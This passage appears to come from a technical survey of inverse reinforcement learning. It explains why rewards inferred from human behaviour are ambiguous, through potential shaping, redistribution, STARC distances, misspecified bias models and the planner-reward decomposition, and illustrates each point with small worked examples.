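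Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is harder to detect. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. After discounting, the two cancel, leaving only the starting state's potential. Every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the comparison between plans doesn't change.

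A person moves along a chain of three places, A, B and C, and the journey ends at C. The action "go" moves her one place along, and "back" returns her to A, or keeps her there if she is already in A. Entering C gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. We then assign a potential of 10 to B and 0 to A and C.

| Move | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
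| Go, from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Back, staying in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go, from B to C | 1 | −9 |
| Back, from B to A | 0 | −10 |

The trip from A to C is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the first reward and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the second. In B, going on is worth 0.19 more than turning back and starting again under both rewards. We therefore can't tell the two rewards apart from anything she does in this world, even though the first means that she wants to reach C and the second means that she enjoys getting to B so much that she puts up with C afterwards.

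The third change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. Skalse and Abate call it S′-redistribution, and illustrate it with a slippery grid on which a step to the right lands straight ahead or on one of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward function might give 1 for every outcome, and another might give −1 for straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, and only the average affects the choice of a person who can't control where she lands. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

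Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who uses either of the two softmax models, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, can detect every change to the reward except potential shaping, redistribution and combinations of the two. An observer who assumes perfect choice also can't detect scaling or any other change that keeps the same actions best. If two roads are equally good and a driver happens to use only one, this observer can't tell that the other is as good.

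### A reward that always fits

Cao and colleagues wrote down every reward that fits a softmax chooser. With $\beta = 1$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the observed probability of each action, they are

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

The observer can pick any numbers for $v$, one per state. The formula then gives exactly one reward that reproduces the behaviour, and under that reward $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$.

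Setting $v$ to zero everywhere leaves $r = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This reward, the logarithm of the observed probabilities, always fits the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants. Suppose a driver turns left at some junction 90 per cent of the time and right the rest of the time. The reward is then −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1, so the soft value of the junction is $\ln 1 = 0$. The same holds at every other junction, so the future adds nothing to the value of either turn, and the softmax rule gives back the observed 90 per cent.

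A reward that only favours the actions the driver took contains the same information as a cloned policy. If roadworks close the road the driver was turning left to reach, neither can help find another route.

### When the world changes

This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by a combination of scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. If a person chooses by softmax, any reward that fits her behaviour therefore ranks every policy correctly in that environment. The logarithm of her choice probabilities is one such reward. If the observer instead assumes that she chooses perfectly, a reward that fits is guaranteed only to identify the best policies, which is still enough to do the task well.

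Suppose the way out of A jams, so that "go" leaves the traveller in A. A learner that had settled on the shaped reward and stored it as one number per action would still assign 9 to "go" in A. It would collect 9 at every step while staying in A, for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Even if it started in B, one step from C, where the person wanted it to go, it would turn back. Going on to C is worth −9 under this reward, while returning to A and pressing "go" forever is worth −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71.

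This happened because the learner stored rewards per action. It never saw "go" leave anyone in A, and behaviour in the old world does not constrain the reward for that transition, so the learner assigned it 9. Potential shaping alone would have added 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for staying in A. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the best policies under any transition probabilities, as long as the reward is attached to transitions and the discount rate stays the same.

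The same failure occurs when the slippery grid dries out and every step goes straight. The first reward is now 1 for a step to the right and the second is −1, so two rewards that were equivalent on the slippery grid make the machine go in opposite directions.

A change in the discount factor can cause a similar problem. If B has a potential of 100, the two "go" moves give rewards of 90 and −99. At a discount factor of 0.9, the trip from A is worth 0.9, as before. At 0.95, it is worth 90 − 0.95 × 99 = −4.05, so the machine stays in A.

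Skalse and Abate proved that these examples generalise. If the transition probabilities differ at all between the old world and the new, even in one state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs that are as far apart as possible in the new world. The same is true of any change in the discount rate, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that a typical learner will pick a disastrous reward. A learner that prefers small or sparse rewards would have no reason to add a potential of 100. That preference comes from the designer, though, and we can't tell from the old behaviour whether it is right.

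### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The obvious way to measure the distance between two rewards is to subtract one list of numbers from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. By this measure, the two rewards in the chain are 16.8 apart, although they lead to identical behaviour. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for entering C are only 0.02 apart, but the traveller goes to C under the first and stays away under the second.

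Skalse and Abate's alternative is a family of measures called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". It removes the differences that don't matter before measuring the rest:

1. Choose any fixed policy and compute $V(s)$, its expected return from each state under the reward $R$. Then replace the reward for each action by $\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$. This removes potential shaping and redistribution.
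2. Divide the resulting list of numbers by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), which removes scale.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two standardised lists.

If the fixed policy in the chain is "always go", the values of A and B are 0.9 and 1 under the original reward, and 0.9 and −9 under the shaped one. After step 1, both columns of the table become 0, −0.09, 0 and −0.19. Each number is what the traveller would lose by taking that action once before carrying on as usual. The distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0, as it is for any two rewards that rank all policies alike. The distance between the rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 is 1, the maximum.

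The STARC distance is useful because it bounds regret, the return lost by following the wrong reward. The largest possible regret, as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed positive multiples of the STARC distance. Skalse and Abate proved that any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

A STARC distance is always calculated for one environment and one discount rate. In the original chain, the distance between the original and the shaped reward is 0. After the way out of A jams, the distance is 0.998 if the learned rewards are stored per action.

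### Remedies and what they cost

An observer can determine the reward if they already know the reward for one action in every state. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives one equation per state for the unknown $v$, and these equations always have exactly one solution. In the chain, knowing that "back" has a reward of 0 rules out the shaped reward, which gives "back" in B a reward of −10. The researchers who studied readers of online fiction made this kind of assumption when they set the reward for stopping to zero. However, an error in the assumed reward carries over to the other inferred rewards. If going back from B actually has a reward of −1 but the observer assumes it is 0, they will infer a reward of 2 for entering C and −0.9 for moving from A to B.

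Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward, for example by making it depend only on the state, as adversarial IRL does. This would exclude the shaped reward in the chain, which gives different rewards for "go" and "back" in the same state. Cao and colleagues found the exact conditions under which this restriction is enough, and a test of whether any state-only reward fits the behaviour, so the data can sometimes refute the assumption. But the restriction fails when states alternate in a fixed pattern. If every step leads from day to night or from night to day, then adding 9 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 10 from every night-time one changes no choice, because the discounted night-time penalty cancels the daytime bonus before it (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0).

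Abbeel and Ng restrict the reward more tightly, to a weighted sum of known features. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this restriction on a simulated firm deciding how much to invest. Observing the firm under two levels of market volatility did not identify an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward combined sales, remaining capital and new investment, they recovered it exactly, but they had built the true reward from those three features. Researchers studying a real person have to guess the features, and no amount of data will let them find a reward outside the class they assume.

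A deadline can also help. If a traveller is in A with one step left, the original reward gives her no reason to prefer "go" to "back", since she can't reach C in time. With the shaped reward, she would choose "go" for the 9. Cao and colleagues proved that watching how choices change as the deadline approaches can identify a reward that stays constant over time, provided that the actions are varied enough and the observer knows what the final state is worth. The observer also needs many runs, because each one reaches the deadline only once.

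If an observer watches softmax agents with the same reward act in two sufficiently different worlds, or with two different discount rates, the observer can usually determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential in the first world and a different potential in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward.

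The chain shows what "sufficiently different" means. Watching the traveller after the way out of A jams would rule out the shaped reward, because she would press "go" and "back" equally often in A, not always "go" as she would under the shaped reward. But a reward of −9 for entering C and −1 for any other move still fits her behaviour in both worlds. To rule that out, the observer could watch a traveller with a different discount rate in the original chain.

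Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. The test stacks the two sets of transition probabilities into one matrix and checks its rank, the number of independent columns. With $n$ states, the two worlds identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2n - 1$. All 100 pairs of randomly generated worlds passed, and so did a 100-square grid with two levels of random slipping. But small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so the test needs a safety margin when it relies on estimates. The simulated experts also followed the softmax rule exactly and shared one reward. With two real people, the observer would have to assume that both want the same things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person adapt as the world changes, which assumes instead that the person's reward stays fixed.

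Observing people in any number of environments can't reveal how much they value things their actions don't affect. Rolland and colleagues proved this for what economists call exogenous variables, such as the weather. An observer might watch a man in a hundred cities and learn exactly how he feels about getting wet, but not how much he likes sunshine for its own sake, because nothing he does there makes the sun shine. That missing information would matter if an assistant were helping him decide where to live.

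An imperfectly known reward is sometimes good enough for the next environment. In a simulated grid where wind pushes the traveller about, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward from any number of experts, and after four experts, each in a different pattern of wind, further ones added nothing. The recovered reward was wrong but still produced the best policy in a new pattern of wind. They give another rank test for whether such transfer is safe, but it requires knowing the new environment in advance.

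An observer who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them to infer the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that if the learner may choose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as far as theory allows. For example, an observer could offer someone a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then adjust the odds after each answer. Each answer from a perfect chooser halves the range of possible values for the certain outcome, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth. This is practical in a laboratory or a video game, but nobody can redesign the consequences of a person's actions at work or at home.

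In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a less demanding arrangement, in which the machine acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever it surprises her by doing worse than she would have, she demonstrates what she wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. They note that cooperative IRL leaves the ambiguity in place because it considers only one environment, and they suggest combining it with their sequence of tasks. The person would then have to put up with some mistakes so that the machine could get the missing information. This is acceptable when the machine takes a wrong turn on the way home, but much less so when the mistake can't be undone.

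## What happens when the assumed model of the human is wrong

All these ambiguities arise even when the observer's behavioural model is correct. Real people never choose exactly as the model predicts, so the observer can reach a definite but false answer.

The cyclist who takes the flat road on 80 per cent of days shows how this happens. The estimate of 3.39 for the hill assumed that he knows how long each road takes. Suppose he wrongly believes that the hilly road takes 15 minutes instead of 10. In his mind it is then worth $-7.5-w$, against −7 for the flat road, so

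$$w + 0.5 = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad w = 0.89.$$

The hill is as bad to him as 1.8 minutes of riding, rather than 6.8, so he usually takes the wrong road. Given the real times, the hilly road is worth −5.89 to him and the flat one −7, and he would take the hill on about 75 per cent of days if someone told him those times. An assistant that relied on the estimate of 3.39 would keep him on the flat road, and another year of rides would only make the assistant more confident in that estimate.

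### Mistakes that do not average out

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random slips that become rarer as they become more costly. Many human errors are systematic, pushing a person's choices in the same direction every time. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, described a range of them as changes to the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner uses to work out the value of each state:

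$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action. The assumed model of the human can be wrong about each part of this equation in a different way.

| Bias | What changes in the equation |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
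| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, seem more probable than they are |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains, and large amounts of either seem smaller |
| Neglect of duration | The most intense moment counts, not the sum of all of them |
| Short planning | $\gamma$ is too low, or the person looks only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that |

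Habits fit the equation less well. The cyclist may have started taking the flat road while the other was closed and never reconsidered, in which case his rides are weak evidence of how he feels about hills. He may also be new to the area and still finding out which road he likes.

People can be wrong about what is possible as well as how long it takes. In an example from *Data for IRL*, a walker takes the long way round because she doesn't know about the shortcut. IRL assumes that she does, so it infers that something along the longer route attracts her. This resembles the error of assuming the wrong set of options, which led a robot to infer that a shopper liked expensive peanuts.

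### Building temptation and false beliefs into the model

An obvious remedy is to include the biases in the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

Someone with a fixed discount factor never changes her mind merely because time has passed, but a hyperbolic discounter does. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter values a reward $d$ days away at $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. She takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money feels like $55. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since they feel like $3.44 and $3.23, but when the thirtieth day arrives, she takes the $100 instead.

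In the paper's main example, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Neither preference alone explains this, because if she wanted the café she would have kept walking, and if she wanted a doughnut she would have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. But her route makes sense if she is a *naive* hyperbolic discounter, who plans as though her future self will weigh her options the way she does now.

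An observer can use her lapse to estimate how much she values the café. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doughnut is worth 6 and the café is worth $c$. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is two steps away, the other is three and the café is five. She sets out for the café, so $c/6$ is more than $6/3$ and $c$ is above 12. She then goes into the second shop when the café is only two steps further on, so 6 is more than $c/3$ and $c$ is below 18. The café is therefore worth between two and three times as much to her as a doughnut, even though she ate the doughnut.

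A *sophisticated* discounter foresees the temptation. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If this route also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. To handle this ambiguity, Evans and colleagues' program starts with a prior over the person's utilities, beliefs, type of discounting, strength of discounting and level of noise, and updates them jointly using Bayes' theorem. The resulting inferences depend on one another. For example, the noodle shop must be attractive to Beth if she was sure it was open, but her route is no evidence of how much she likes noodles if she knew it was closed.

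In another example, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and the program inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person preferred the doughnut shop, and has to treat the café visit as noise. The program's conclusion is weak, but it is based on only three meals.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. The 120 participants in the first experiment had already seen two earlier trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. The model's inferences about biases were therefore much like people's, but the experiment cannot show that either are right, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have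 no real preferences to check.

### Good predictions and wrong wants

Machine learning usually selects models by how well they predict, but a model that captures a person's biases correctly may not predict best. What a person wants is always a hidden quantity, and Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that when a model is wrong, predicting observable data well does not ensure correct answers about hidden quantities.

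Steinhardt and Owain Evans, the first author of the restaurant study, applied the argument to IRL. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model with her true goal could score 100 per cent, but a small error in how it represents her planning could pull it below 99, and the false model would then predict her actions better. The mistake becomes apparent only when a shortcut to the goal opens up and she takes it.

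One could reply that a model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as what she chooses to work on and when. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but point to a precedent in language modelling. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on such trees predicted text less well than models that treated it as a plain sequence of words.

They also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, since waiting makes the work no easier and slightly reduces the reward. After six days of waiting, IRL with the usual noisy-rational model assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finished it, the model explained all her behavior as noise, and its estimate returned almost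 to where it started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Even a model that perfectly predicts what a person would do in every circumstance can be wrong about what that person wants. A smoker might keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, because he is sure he would relapse. A model that assumes he values smoking would correctly predict his behavior, but an assistant that offered him cigarettes would not be helping him.

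The data are another problem, because IRL needs a list of states and actions, and most records of human life do not come in that form. In a video of two pilots flying a plane, the action that matters may be a nudge of the controls or a nod. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reflects what he values. Any program that converts the video into actions must either count the blow as an action or leave it out, and the IRL algorithm works from the result, with no access to the pilot's thoughts.

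Most records are also short. Internet companies hold brief snapshots of many people more often than a long history of one, which makes individual plans hard to recover. Similarly, if a candidate gains two points between polls of different voters, two per cent may have switched to her, or six per cent may have switched to her and four per cent away. Longer records have gaps, so a log might show a student reading course notes every night but omit the exam. In an example from *Data for IRL*, an agent fetches a key from one corner of a room and opens a chest in another. Without a feature recording who has the key, maximum entropy IRL infers that the path itself is rewarding. The causal-entropy version handles this case much better, though not missing features in general.

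### How much error the standard models tolerate

These examples don't tell us how wrong a model can be before its answers become unreliable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the question exact. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and $g$ the one that the person really follows. If her true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and, given unlimited data, settles on some reward $R_h$ with

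$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$. The definition also requires the reward inferred using $f$ to be close enough when $f$ is correct, and it excludes any $g$ that produces behaviour that is impossible under $f$. The 2023 paper uses two standards of closeness. Under the first, the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true one. Under the second, it must rank all policies the same way.

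| Assumed model | Right best policies if | Right ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | No error of any kind | Not guaranteed even without error |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person's most frequent action in every state is the best one | Only the value of $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |

Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the three. If the cyclist takes the better road on most days, for whatever reason, the observer will correctly identify it as better. But the cyclist with the false belief takes the worse road on most days, and so does anyone who usually gives in to temptation. The guarantee does not cover these cases, which are the ones where an assistant could help most.

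A wrong $\beta$ is harmless only while the choices stay the same. Suppose the cyclist who knows the real times has a $\beta$ of 0.5. His taking the flat road 80 per cent of the time then means that he dislikes the hill as much as 9.5 extra minutes of riding. An observer who assumes a $\beta$ of 1 infers 6.8 minutes, but still correctly concludes that he prefers the flat road when it takes 14 minutes. If roadworks lengthen that road to 18 minutes, the observer will wrongly send him over the hill.

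None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would still leave the ranking of policies roughly right. They tested this using the STARC distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and found that it is not guaranteed.

Suppose a woman can give up 90 units of reward now to gain 101 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the deal is worth 0.9 × 101 − 90 = 0.9 to her, and she accepts it 71 per cent of the time under the softmax rule. An observer who knows what she gives up but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer a gain of 99.9. At her real discount factor, that estimate makes the deal worth −0.1, so it looks bad. If she instead gives up 900 to gain 1,001, the deal is still worth 0.9 to her, but the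 observer's estimate makes it worth −9. The error grows with the amounts she trades between present and future, and her behaviour does not limit those amounts.

Skalse and Abate proved that this happens in every environment where actions make a difference. However small the error in the discount factor, no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance can hold. Two unrelated rewards are roughly 0.5 apart. The result covers all three standard models and almost any other model that uses a fixed discount factor. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

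The same limit applies when the transition probabilities are wrong, even for just one action in one state. If an action leads to a gain of 1,000 or a loss of 1,000 with equal probability, it is worth nothing on average. An observer who puts the chance of the gain at 51 per cent will value it at 20. People who hold false beliefs about the world create this kind of mismatch, because they plan with different probabilities from the ones the observer uses.

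A third result concerns small changes in the observed policy, which can come from a slightly wrong model or just from too few observations. Suppose that a cyclist chooses the flat road over the hilly one on 50.25 per cent of days. With $\beta = 1$, this implies that the flat road is worth 0.01 more to him. At 49.75 per cent it is worth 0.01 less, so the ranking reverses. No sample of realistic size can distinguish these two policies. Skalse and Abate proved that for any continuous behavioural model, including both softmax models, arbitrarily close policies can come from rewards with opposite rankings. They concede that this example alone is not very worrying, since the person barely prefers one option to the other. Considering only rewards of a fixed size does not help, though, because adding the same large potential to both rewards changes their size without affecting any choice.

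They conclude that IRL should be used cautiously to learn preferences, and suggest examining inferred rewards closely and combining IRL with other sources of data. Restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the bad cases. For example, if only one transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes the best policy. However, few human preferences have that form.

### When small errors stay small

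Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they began with a negative result. They proved that when actions vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very far from the inferred one. They constructed this human by changing the probabilities of only the actions that appear in the data. Real biases are unlikely to affect only those actions.

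Their main theorem excludes such people. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the two policies under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption. They also assume that only one reward fits the data.

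For a wrong discount factor, they bound the divergence between the policies by

$$\frac{2|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. This is in proportion to the error, but the constant can be enormous. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is 8.9. The divergence between a certain choice and an even guess among four actions is only 1.4, so the bound says almost nothing here.

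The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three small grid worlds, the unknown was the value of a goal, and the simulated person heading for it either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilot either misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly. In all of these tests, the error in the reward grew no faster than the error in the human model.

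Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and used it to generate the test data. They then changed the assumed model in stages from near-perfect play to this policy, and the inferred position improved steadily. The last stage had to succeed because the model was then identical to the policy that produced the data, but there was no sudden failure in the earlier stages.

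These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's because the two groups measure different things. Hong and colleagues compare rewards by subtracting their parameters, which can make opposite rewards look nearly equal, while Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits, which rules out potential shaping and redistribution, the two transformations Skalse and Abate use to build their counterexamples. Finally, the hopeful theorem is about the average over data sets, and the discouraging ones are about the worst reward a person could have.

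The cyclist example fits both accounts. If the cost of a minute is fixed and only $w$ is unknown, the observer's error grows in proportion to the cyclist's, as Hong and colleagues would expect. It rises by 0.5 for each minute by which he overestimates the time the hilly road takes. But once he overestimates by more than about 2.8 minutes, the observer recommends the wrong road, so a gradual increase in the reward error can still change the advice abruptly.

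Which result matters more depends on how much the designer already knows. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, better models of people should steadily give better answers. If the unknown is everything a person wants from life, the more encouraging theorem's assumptions are hard to defend, because nobody has a short list of parameters that is sure to include it all. However, Skalse and Abate's theorems show only that bad cases exist, not how often they occur.

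### Biased people can be more informative

Chan and colleagues used simulations instead of real people to measure how often reward inference goes wrong. They explained that a researcher must know a person's true reward to check an inferred one. Any method of finding the true reward relies on assumptions about that person's biases, so if those assumptions are wrong, the check is wrong too.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with one of the biases in the table above acted for up to 30 steps, and an observer who knew the bias and its strength used Bayes' theorem to infer the reward. For every type of bias except the one based on loss aversion, at least one strength made the true reward easier to infer than if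 the person had been perfectly rational. Optimism helped most when each bias was at its best setting, but many other settings made inference harder.

The cyclist shows how imperfect choices can reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect chooser with $w = 3.39$ would take the flat road every day, which reveals only that $w$ is above 2. His lapses show how close the two options are. Chan and colleagues proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect behaviour. They give a similar example in which a driver who plans well merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake at once, which reveals her preference.

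This benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as noisy, the result could be worse than making no inference. Suppose an observer starts by giving $w = 0.89$ and $w = 3.39$ a 50 per cent chance each, and does not know that the cyclist is wrong about the hilly road. After ten rides, eight of them on the flat road, the observer will think the false value about 850 times as probable as the true one.

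An approximate model of the bias may be enough. In the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Similarly, an observer who thinks the cyclist overestimates the hilly road by three minutes, when the real figure is five, infers a $w$ of 1.89 and recommends the right road. An editor's note to Steinhardt's post likewise argues that hand-written models of human bias will be incomplete but better than assuming a perfect human, and that researchers can improve them as failures appear. Someone still has to know which bias to include, and learning the biases from the behaviour itself raises other problems.

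### People who are still learning what they like

The models so far assume that a person's policy stays fixed while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is a film service whose new user tries a range of genres before discovering he likes thrillers. The user knows how much he enjoys each film, but the service sees only which films he picks.

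What the service can learn depends on how he learns. He may be a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The service can then find his favourite by predicting that whatever he picked last time is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than his own.

His other preferences may remain unknown. Someone who picks thrillers every time could think all genres are equally good or every other genre is worthless, and he would have no regrets in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recover the full reward from such a learner, however long it observes him. If thrillers disappeared from the catalogue, the service would have no way to tell what to offer him.

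A learner might instead choose by the softmax rule, using estimates of his own enjoyment that gradually become accurate. He still picks every genre occasionally, so the service can count how often he picks each one and take logarithms, as the observer did with the cyclist. The errors from his early exploration shrink as he makes more choices. If the cyclist chose at random for his first 100 rides and then took the flat road 80 per cent of the time, this method would give $w = 2.62$ after 200 rides and 3.21 after 1,000, approaching 3.39 with further rides.

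Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The bound is weak for options that the learner rarely picks. It also requires the learner's estimates to become perfect eventually, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic for people with limited reasoning ability. For example, a cyclist who never tries the hilly road again will go on believing that it takes 15 minutes.

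## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Nobody can list all of a person's biases in advance, so an observer might try to learn them from behaviour along with the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that if the biases can be anything, a person's behaviour fits every possible reward. It also argued that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help.

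### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a pair. One half is the reward function $R$. The other is the behavioural model, which they call a *planner* and write as $p$. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer sees only the policy that the two halves produce together:

$$\pi = p(R).$$

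To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) assume that the observer knows how the world works and exactly what the person would do in every situation. Watching for longer would then teach the observer nothing. The remaining task is to split the person's policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their one-line proof uses the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

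This ambiguity is worse than the one caused by potential shaping, because it remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every environment. An observer who knows the behavioural model can usually remove the ambiguity from potential shaping by watching people in enough different environments.

The premise that a person is a planner and a reward is open to question. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues that identifying people's values with the rewards or expected values their brains represent is incomplete, because reward can also be located elsewhere in thought. If she is right, the observer's task is probably harder, since there are more hidden parts to tell apart.

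### Five explanations of one habit

A man finds cake and fruit in his kitchen every evening, and he always eats the cake. Suppose he would really rather eat the fruit, which is worth 1 to him while the cake is worth 0, but temptation adds 1.5 to the pull of anything sweet. That is the true explanation in the table below, but the other four fit his behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | How he chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What an assistant would serve |
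|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Adds 1.5 to anything sweet, then takes the higher | 0 | 1 | Fruit |
| Indifferent | Takes the cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy | Takes the higher immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lower immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| True, reversed | Flips the sign of both rewards, then chooses as in the true explanation | 0 | −1 | Cake |

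Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations *degenerate*, because an observer can build them from the policy without learning anything about the man. The greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 to exactly what he does, so it treats every mistake as something he wants. The anti-greedy explanation is its double negative, in which he wants to avoid everything he does and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. The last row applies the same double negative to the true explanation.

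An assistant that maximises the anti-greedy reward happens to serve the right food when there are only two. But in a longer task, it would try to undo everything the man does, including what he does well.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that doesn't know the reward can't fall back on a policy that is reasonably good whatever the reward turns out to be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved that no such policy exists for machines that observe a distorted version of their true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people, whose behaviour is a distorted signal of what they want if nobody knows their planner.

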